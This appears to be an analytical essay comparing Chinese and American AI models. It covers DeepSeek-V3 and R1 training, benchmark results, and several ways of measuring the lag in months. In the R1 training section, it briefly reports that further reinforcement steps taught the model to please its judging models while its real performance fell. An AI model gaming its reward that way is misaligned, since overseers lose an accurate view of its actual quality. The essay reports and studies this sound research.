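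The best comparison is Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that the American company Meta released in July 2024. It has no separate experts, so it uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the same rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11.5 times as much as V3. The two models were trained on similar amounts of text, so almost all of the difference in compute comes from the number of active parameters. V3 also scored higher on most tests. Some of that advantage comes from training later, which lets any lab draw on what others have published.

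V3 also used less compute than the closed American models seem to have needed, but the figures for those models are much less certain because their owners don't publish the inputs. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, lists the March 2025 version of V3 at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It considers 2.1 × 10^25 likely for GPT-4, about six times as much, and labels its figure of 2.7 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as speculative.

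Outsiders could not observe DeepSeek's chip-hours, but the compute estimate gives a rough check on them. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is around a third of an H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is normal for large training runs, and a smaller fraction of its 8-bit speed. Anyone can confirm the number of active parameters from the published weights. The token count comes only from DeepSeek, but the reported hours are about what a competent team would need for a run of that size.

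### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek started with V3's base model, which could continue a text but had not yet learned to act as an assistant. DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

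Each training step started with 32 questions whose answers a program could check, such as contest mathematics, programming problems and multiple-choice science questions. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, writing out its reasoning before its answer. In mathematics, an attempt earned a point if the final answer matched the correct one. For programming problems, software ran the code against test cases. Attempts also earned credit for putting the reasoning and answer in their proper places, but no one graded the reasoning itself.

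The team then compared each attempt with the others at the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn from the question, so the method needs questions that the model can sometimes answer.

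Two more terms keep the model from changing too fast. One caps the effect of any single update, and the other penalizes the model for drifting from a saved copy of itself, which the team refreshed every 400 steps. DeepSeek calls the procedure group relative policy optimization. An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The second model takes a lot of memory, and its prediction is hard to make when the first model may revise its reasoning a thousand tokens later.

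R1-Zero's answers grew longer over 10,400 training steps because attempts that checked a result or tried a second approach were right more often, so training reinforced those habits. The reward did not favor length itself. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when the team took the most common of many answers to each problem.

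R1-Zero showed that a strong base model could learn to reason at length without human-written solutions to imitate. This mattered to rivals because correct answers are much easier to collect than careful explanations. It also mattered for judging China's lag, because OpenAI had not published how it trained o1 and DeepSeek now had a working method of its own.

The team drew attention to an "aha moment" in which the model began to use the word "wait" much more often while rechecking its work. The word was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But at about step 8,200 the team also raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which they report made scores and answer lengths jump. The higher limit may therefore explain some of what looks like a spontaneous discovery.

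R1-Zero started from V3, whose training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, although the team said it had not added such material on purpose. Reinforcement learning probably drew out and strengthened abilities that V3 already had in some form. The team suggests this too when it writes that base models have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

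R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English in the same answer, its reasoning was hard to follow, and it solved only 12.2 percent of the problems on Aider, a test of editing code in several programming languages. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages to fix this:

1. The team trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. They took correct solutions from R1-Zero and had human annotators and V3 rewrite them in a more natural style.
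2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained on the combined set.
4. They ran a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, they also rewarded answers that other models judged helpful and harmless. More steps of this kind taught the model to please the judges while its real performance fell.

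Making the model's output more readable lowered some of its scores. The first stage reduced the AIME score to 59.0 percent, and later stages raised it to 79.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the finished R1 scored 71.5 percent, below R1-Zero's 75.8. But R1 solved 53.3 percent of the Aider problems and followed instructions much better than R1-Zero.

### What the *Nature* version added

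DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025, when its low-cost models led investors to sell technology stocks, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. On September 17, the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with a new supplement that put the cost at $294,000, again at $2 per H800 chip-hour. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, training R1 took 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000. The first two figures match the hardware the team described, since 512 chips give 101,000 chip-hours in about 198 hours and 41,000 in about 80 hours.

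R1's headline price is even easier to misread than V3's because it excludes the cost of the base model, which was about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Adding the two official figures gives about $5.87 million, with the same omissions as V3's figure. The R1 figure also leaves out preparatory experiments that the team ran on a smaller model with A100 chips. Still, turning V3's base model into a reasoning model that could compete with o1 added only about 5 percent to the chip-hours. A lab that had already paid for a good base model could therefore catch up in reasoning quickly and cheaply once it knew how.

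Peer review also made DeepSeek explain more of its method. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, reviewed the paper. In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its algorithms.

### Test results

The R1 paper compares both DeepSeek models with GPT-4o (May 2024 version), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) and o1 (December 2024 version). The most informative results are below. All are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, which work like chess ratings.

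| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
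| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 32.9 | 38.9 | 36.2 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 759 | 717 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider (editing code) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |

V3 was clearly better than this version of GPT-4o, losing on only two of the paper's 20 tests: SimpleQA and a test of answering questions from long documents. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 14 tests and lost on six, but the losses included hard science and repairing real software, and Claude led by almost nine points on the software test. V3's biggest wins were in mathematics, and what it learned from the internal R1 model probably explains part of them. GPT-4o and Claude could also interpret images, which V3 and R1 could not.

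V3 led both American models on all three Chinese-language tests. Fifteen months earlier, Ding had told senators that Chinese models trailed even on Chinese prompts, a sign of weakness that V3 did not show.

R1 was roughly equal to o1 in mathematics and programming contests, but behind it in knowledge and some practical coding. The paper gives scores for both models on ten tests, and each scored higher on five. R1 never led by more than 2.5 points, while o1 led by 4.2 on difficult science questions, 8.4 on Aider and 16.9 on SimpleQA. R1's lead on AIME is negligible in practice, at less than one problem on a 30-problem test.

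DeepSeek's models may have seen some of the test questions in training, because V3's base model learned from text up to July 2024, months after students sat the 2024 AIME. The team deleted training passages that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but admitted that this could not catch reworded questions. R1 also slightly outscored o1 on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, after the training text ends, so memorized answers can't explain all of R1's performance.

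People who used the models also rated R1 highly. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model, in rankings adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. Visitors favor pleasant answers as well as correct ones, but DeepSeek had no control over the questions.

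Guo and colleagues also reported that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators, sometimes overthought easy questions, and gave worse answers when shown a few worked examples. They said it was only modestly better than V3 at software engineering, because testing whole programs takes so long that the team had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

R1 was also less safe than o1. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 safety questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for o1 and 22.0 percent for GPT-4o. A separate filter on DeepSeek's service cut R1's rate to 8.5 percent, but people who download the weights don't get that filter and would have to build their own.

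Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. V3 scores 133.1, between Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from September 2024 (132.7) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 (134.3). R1 scores 139.7, well above o1-preview (135.8), an early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, but below the full o1 (142.7). The index is broadly consistent with the test results, though the differences around V3 are too small to rank it reliably against its neighbors.

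### Days between releases

The simplest way to estimate the lag from these results is to count the days between releases. Epoch AI's release dates give the following intervals.

| American model | DeepSeek model | Days between releases | Had DeepSeek matched it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 13, 2024) | V3 (December 26, 2024) | 227 | Yes, on 18 of 20 tests |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version (October 22, 2024) | V3 (December 26, 2024) | 65 | Nearly, but not in hard science or software repair |
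| o1-preview (September 12, 2024) | R1 (January 20, 2025) | 130 | Yes, on Epoch AI's index |
| o1 (December 17, 2024) | R1 (January 20, 2025) | 34 | In mathematics, but not overall |

The 34-day gap between o1 and R1 is the least reliable of these figures. It measures a lag only if R1 matched o1, and on Epoch AI's index it did not. The count also starts on December 17, the date of the version that OpenAI offered to software developers. ChatGPT subscribers had been able to use o1 since December 5, which makes the gap 46 days. The 130-day gap between o1-preview and R1 is easier to defend, because R1 was plainly the better model.

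The 227-day figure, by contrast, may overstate China's lag, because V3 may not have been the first Chinese model to match GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released on September 19, 2024, scores 129.1 on the same index, against 128.8 for the May version of GPT-4o. That would make the lag 129 days, although the difference in scores is far too small to be sure. V3 was also better than GPT-4o, so DeepSeek may have had a model as good as GPT-4o some time before December.

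All of these counts treat a release as the moment when a lab acquires an ability, but labs often finish a model well before they sell it. They may spend months testing it for safety, making it cheaper to run or waiting for a good commercial moment. If an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese lab finishes an equal one in September and releases it immediately, the release dates are two months apart while the abilities are eight months apart. More generally,

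true lag = days between releases + days the American lab waited − days the Chinese lab waited.

OpenAI did wait to release models in this period. It published test results for the full o1 on September 12, 2024, the same day it released o1-preview, so some version of o1 existed at least 130 days before R1 came out. On December 20 it announced o3, a stronger successor, but did not release it until April 16, 2025, 117 days later. When R1 came out, OpenAI's best product was therefore o1, but the best model it had announced was o3, which scores 147.1 on Epoch AI's index. A senator could have used release dates to compare the two countries' products in January 2025, but would also have had to consider o3 to compare what their labs could do.

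DeepSeek also had a working reasoning model before it released R1. It used an internal R1 model to help train V3, so that model existed before December 26, at least 25 days before R1's release. That earlier version may have been weaker than the final one, just as the o3 that OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it sold. The two companies' release delays partly cancel out, but no outsider knows exactly how long both were. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI usually waited longer. If so, R1's true lag behind o1 was closer to the 130 days counted from September than to the 34 counted from December.

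## How is the gap measured, and why do the measures disagree?

R1 came out 34 days after o1, which it nearly matched, and 130 days after o1-preview, which it clearly beat. No American model had exactly R1's abilities, so its lag depends on which similar model an analyst compares it with. Analysts also have to decide whether to count backward or forward in time, and which tests to use to judge two models equal. Depending on these choices, the same Chinese model can be measured as five weeks or eleven months behind the United States.

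### Counting backward and counting forward

The backward-looking lag is the age of the American model that today's best Chinese model equals. The forward-looking lag is the wait until a Chinese model equals today's best American one. The pseudonymous essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that people usually mean the backward-looking lag when they talk about the gap. That measure depends only on existing models, whereas the forward-looking lag is a forecast until a Chinese model equals that American one.

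An invented timeline shows how the two can differ. Suppose that labs release models on the first day of the month, with these scores on some index:

| Date | New American model | New Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 40 | none |
| May, year 1 | 50 | 34 |
| September, year 1 | 60 | 38 |
| January, year 2 | 70 | 54 |

In January of year 2, the best Chinese model scores 54, and no American model ever scored exactly that. There are several ways to fill the hole:

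- Rounding down compares it with the American model just below it, which scored 50 in May. The lag is eight months. This is too long, because the Chinese model is better than the one from May.
- Rounding up compares it with the American model just above it, which scored 60 in September. The lag is four months, which is too short.
- Interpolating assumes steady progress between May and September. A score of 54 is four tenths of the way from 50 to 60, so the lag is 6.4 months.
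- Fitting trend lines uses every release. American scores rise by 2.5 points a month. The straight line that best fits the three Chinese scores rises equally fast, but it reaches only 52 in January of year 2. The American line passed 52 about 7.2 months earlier.

scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing. They also stop one lucky release from deciding the answer. But the result depends on the shape of the curve, and a trend line is slow to register a real change. If the jump from 38 to 54 came from a lasting improvement in Chinese methods, 7.2 months is too long.

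The forward-looking lag is the time China will take to match the American model that scores 70. Chinese models are 18 points short, so at 2.5 points a month the lag is 7.2 months. It equals the backward-looking lag here only because both countries are improving at the same speed. If Chinese progress halves from January onward, the forward-looking lag doubles to 14.4 months, and if Chinese progress doubles, the lag falls to 3.6 months. The backward-looking lag in January is 7.2 months in all three cases. A prediction that chip controls will slow China down is therefore about the forward-looking lag and can't be tested with a backward-looking figure from the same day.

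The two lags also differ for real models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first Chinese model to reach that level was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which scores 150.9 in the figures Epoch AI used in September 2026. It came out on April 7, 2026, exactly eight months after GPT-5, so the forward-looking lag at GPT-5's release was eight months. But GLM-5.1 also outscored GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released in October 2025. GLM-5.1's backward-looking lag was therefore six months if one rounds down to GPT-5 Pro, or 4.6 months if one rounds up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

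### How the ECI puts different tests on one scale

All of these methods need a score that means the same thing for every model. A single test rarely provides one for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right and developers move on to harder tests that nobody ran on the older models.

The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and test $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, then

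$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50 percent on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, the tests WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The formula gives these scores:

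| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point difference in ECI corresponds to 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other, so the size of a score gap also depends on how steeply the test's scores rise with ECI.

The formula can also compare models that never took the same test. If one model scores 59 percent on WeirdML and another scores 25 percent on ARC-AGI, the first should be about ten ECI points ahead. Epoch AI requires at least four usable scores for each model. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, choosing values that fit as many of the scores as possible. Models that took several tests link those tests to one another. The index now draws on 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*,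 developed the method with 179 models and 38 tests. They had 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible combinations, so their results relied heavily on the formula.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the scores of two models, GPT-5 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its *FAQ* warns that the values mean nothing by themselves. Percentage differences between scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 scored 66 percent higher than GPT-4 on the original scale of Ho and colleagues (2.65 against 1.60), but it scores 19 percent higher on the ECI (150 against about 126).

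A lag in months avoids this problem. Stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change which American models score just above and just below a Chinese one, so the lag measured against either model stays the same.

The more serious weakness is that the ECI combines every ability into one number. Ho and colleagues compared their statistical model's predictions with actual scores and found that Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software but worse on a test with images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. R1 was just as uneven, since it matched o1 in mathematics but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. If a lab were two months behind in programming and a year behind in something else, its ECI would suggest a lag somewhere in between, which would be wrong for both.

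### Where Epoch AI's seven months come from

Every frontier model from 2023 through the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI. Over that period Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI measured the lag on each day by taking the best Chinese model so far and finding the last date when the best American model scored no higher. It treated scores within one point as equal.

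The maximum lag was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, 2023. No Chinese model matched it until May 2024. Epoch AI doesn't name the model that did, but it was almost certainly DeepSeek-V2, which came out on May 7. Even the maximum depends on small differences in scores. In the figures Epoch AI used in September 2026, V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4, too far to count as a match under the one-point rule. By those figures, the first match would be Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released on June 7, and the maximum would be almost 15 months.

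Epoch AI doesn't name the models behind the minimum either. Based on its table, they appear to be Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (ECI 144.0) and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (145.3), which was released exactly four months later, on July 25, 2025. OpenAI's o3 came out between the two, but it scored 1.5 points higher than the Qwen model. The next-shortest gap is 4.3 months, between R1 and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview.

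These pairs fit the published range only if the count starts at the matched American model's release, which amounts to rounding down. If the count started when a better American model replaced that one, R1 would be 34 days behind, so the minimum could not be four months.

One row of the table implies a gap shorter than the minimum, but it combines two versions of V3. It gives a single score of 136.5, dated December 26, 2024, to both the original model and a stronger update from March 2025, so the December score partly reflects abilities released in March. With that score, V3 would have matched o1-mini after only three and a half months. Epoch AI's later figures separate the two versions, at 133.1 for the original and 137.1 for the update.

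The seven-month figure is an average over days, so it includes the periods between Chinese releases, when the lag grows by a day every day. It also combines the long lag behind GPT-4 with the much shorter lags of 2025. It is a fair summary of those three years but a poor estimate of the lag on any particular date.

### Eight points, or four months?

Epoch AI notes that the gap between the US and China closely resembles the gap between closed and open-weight models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Its comparison of closed and open-weight models is therefore a useful proxy for the gap between the countries, although it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

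That comparison covers January 1 to May 28, 2026. In it, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was 8 points behind the best closed one on average, and that this amounted to four months. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points should take

$$\frac{8}{14} \times 12 \approx 6.9\ \text{months}.$$

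Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding that an open-weight model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI drew many random samples from its collection of test scores and recalculated the index for each one. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. A model that scored higher in 60 of 1,000 samples would therefore count as having caught up, even though it scored lower in the other 940.

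When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate, the average lag rose from four months to six. The rule therefore explains about two of the 2.9 missing months. The rest probably comes from the uneven pace of releases, which a single yearly rate smooths over, and from where the count starts. Epoch AI counts from the most recent date on which the leading closed model was still within the open-weight model's reach. Read literally, the count starts only when a better model replaces that closed model, which is closer to rounding up.

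The 5 percent rule is suitable for judging whether we can be confident that an open-weight model is still behind a particular closed one, but less suitable for estimating a lag. A model with few test scores has a more uncertain ECI, so it beats stronger rivals in more of the random samples and appears less far behind. Six months is the better single estimate for early 2026.

The yearly rate matters just as much when converting points to months. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gap would equal 16 months of progress. A country can therefore fall further behind in points while its lag in months gets shorter, because the whole field has sped up. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months.

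Epoch AI had previously found that open-weight models lagged by only three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. This seems hard to reconcile with the seven-month lag for Chinese models over almost the same period. The figures differ partly because the best open-weight models were not always Chinese. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scores more than three points above the best Chinese model of that month. The two estimates also use different rules for deciding when one model has matched another, which may explain the rest of the difference.

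### What a 2.7 percent lead means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". It relied on visitors' votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

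Arena's ratings follow the Elo system from chess, which turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. If model A is $d$ points above model B, and we ignore ties, A should win a share of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

of their comparisons. For 39 points this comes to 55.6 percent. Visitors would prefer the American answer about 56 times in 100 and the Chinese answer about 44 times. That is a small but real advantage. For comparison, GPT-4 was 174 points above the best open-weight model in May 2023, which means winning 73 percent of the time.

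The 2.7 percent has no such meaning, because only differences between ratings affect the chance of winning. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing anything about the models. The top two would then have 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4 percent. Adding 1,000 instead would make it 1.6 percent. The result also depends on which rating you divide by. Stanford HAI gives the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight one as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another.

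News reports made the confusion worse. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", and that it had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% is a percentage of an Arena rating, while the older numbers are differences in test scores, so they can't be compared. On Arena's scale, the American lead had grown since February 2025, when R1 was only 5 points behind o1, a gap at which users would prefer each model about half the time.

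The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is equal to about five months of progress. This is only an approximation, because the ratings may have drifted as the mix of models and voters changed, but it is close to the ECI's estimate of the lag for the same period. Much of the apparent conflict between "effectively closed" and "several months behind" comes from measuring the gap in points in one case and in months in the other.

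Votes also measure something different from tests. If most visitors ask questions that any good model can answer, the ratings will be close even if the models differ greatly on hard problems. Stanford HAI also cites research showing that training a model on extra data from Arena-style votes improves its results on tests based on Arena, so part of a high rating may come from training on what Arena's voters prefer.

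### One model, several lags

These choices greatly affect the estimated lag of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese startup Moonshot released on July 16, 2026. scaling01 calculated that lag in several ways, using the ECI and an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Method | Lag of Kimi K3, in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, rounding up | 1.2 |
| Artificial Analysis index, rounding down | 1.6 |
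| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| ECI, rounding up | 4.4 |
| ECI, rounding down | 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| ECI, forward-looking | 11 |

The choice of index affects the measured lag more than whether it is rounded up or down. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job in many steps. K3 is strong at both. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better guide to general capability. This seems right, though a company choosing a programming assistant might reasonably care more about the shorter lag.

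Moonshot's own choice of tests favored K3 even more. It published results for 35 tests, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested long documents, biology or cybersecurity. scaling01 also found no serious mathematics among them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

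The 11 months in the last row is the least certain figure. It runs from April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, to March 2027, when scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches the same level. March 2027 is less than eight months after K3's release. Epoch AI had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 estimated one of 161, with a likely range of 158 to 166. Anthropic employees had been using a version of the model since February 24, and counting from that date would add six weeks.

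Even with one index and one method, the scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI later gave K3 an ECI of 157.3, with a 90 percent interval from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed 157.3 in February 2026, which makes the lag about five months. It passed the low end of the interval in early December 2025 and the high end in mid-April 2026, so the lag could be anywhere from three months to a little over seven. A reported one-month change in the lag based on a single release is therefore almost certainly noise.

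### Public tests and private tests

A model's training data may include the questions from any public test, a problem known as contamination, and this may have happened with DeepSeek-V3. A lab can also train a model heavily on tasks that resemble a popular test, without using the actual questions, which raises the model's score more than its general ability.

At 14 points a year, one ECI point equals 26 days of progress. If contamination or narrow practice raises a Chinese model's score by three points but doesn't affect American models' scores, the measured lag shrinks by 2.6 months. If every lab's scores are inflated by the same amount, the gap doesn't change.

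Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on tests whose questions are kept secret, plausibly because the developers of open-weight models work harder at raising public scores. It concludes that its four-month estimate may be too low, but doesn't say by how much. American labs have faced suspicion too. Stanford HAI reports that critics accused Meta of using special variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards and perhaps of training on test questions, which Meta disputed.

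Private tests reduce the problem, but outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. Testers also have to send the questions to the developer's computers to test a closed model, while they can run an open-weight model on their own.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. Developers tend to publish their best results, and outside testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running tests itself and by using leaderboards that include results unfavorable to the developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, also runs its own tests of Chinese models.

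### Cost and settings

A model's score also depends on how the tester runs it. Users can choose how much reasoning most reasoning models do, and more reasoning usually produces better answers at a higher price. In the Stanford HAI report, a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 69.6 percent on a test of software tool use with reasoning on and 58.3 percent with it off. Comparing one lab's model with reasoning on to another's with it off could create or hide a lag of many months.

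The ECI doesn't fully solve this, because it compares models under a mixture of conditions. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 at several settings, from low effort to extra high, and gives them all the same ECI. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the index's scores come from outside sources, which use different supporting software for different models.

The measured lag also depends on how much each model is allowed to spend. Suppose that an American and a Chinese model both solve 70 percent of a set of tasks with no spending limit. With a limit of $1 per task, the American model still solves 70 percent but the Chinese one solves only 55, a level that American models reached at that price ten months earlier. The lag is then zero without a limit and ten months with one. scaling01 suspects that a limit does widen the real gap, because K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and uses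 its reasoning less efficiently than American models. A limit can also favor a Chinese model if it is cheap enough to get more done for $1. The lag at a fixed price is more relevant to a company with millions of routine tasks, while the best result at any price is more relevant to an official worried about a single devastating cyberattack.

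## How far behind have Chinese open-weight models been since R1?

From May 2025 to July 2026, new Chinese flagships mostly came out four to eight months behind American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag grew in the second half of 2025 and shrank in the first half of 2026, ending close to where it started. Chinese models caught up in contest mathematics but stayed well behind in hacking and long programming tasks.

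### From R1-0528 to Kimi K3

The table places each Chinese release between two American models that were the best in the world when they came out. The shorter lag in each range treats the Chinese model as equal to the better of the two, and the longer lag treats it as equal to the weaker. Most of the scores are Epoch AI's from May 2026, but the Kimi K3 row uses the preliminary score that scaling01 calculated in July.

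| Chinese model | Release date | ECI | Position among American models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | 142.2 | About level with o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 25, 2025 | 145.8 | Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 145.6 | Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 6.7–7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 1, 2025 | 146.5 | Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 7.5–8.2 |
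| Kimi K2.5 | January 27, 2026 | 148.2 | Between Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 5.7–6.6 |
| GLM-5 | February 11, 2026 | 146.6 | Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 9.9–10.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 7, 2026 | 149.9 | Level with GPT-5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | Between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 155.5 | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

The best Chinese score rose by less than one point between July and December 2025, while the best American score rose by about six. Chinese models gained nine points in the next seven and a half months, which brought the lag back down. GLM-5 has the longest lag in the table, but it was never the best Chinese model, because Moonshot had released the stronger Kimi K2.5 two weeks earlier. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each held the lead within China at some point, so anyone who watched only DeepSeek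 would have overestimated the national lag for much of this period.

A single row can easily be wrong by a couple of months. For example, Epoch AI later raised GLM-5.1's score by about one point, which cut its lag from eight months to six or less.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't stay near the top for long. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes the next two months as gloomy for Chinese models. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October. Chinese labs released only smaller, faster models, and the best open-weight model fell 12 points behind the best closed one.

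Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cut that gap to three points on October 23. It scored 55 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores of 53 for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, and 58 for Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro had therefore passed one September model and was close behind another, so its lag was less than two months, about the same as K3's on that index.

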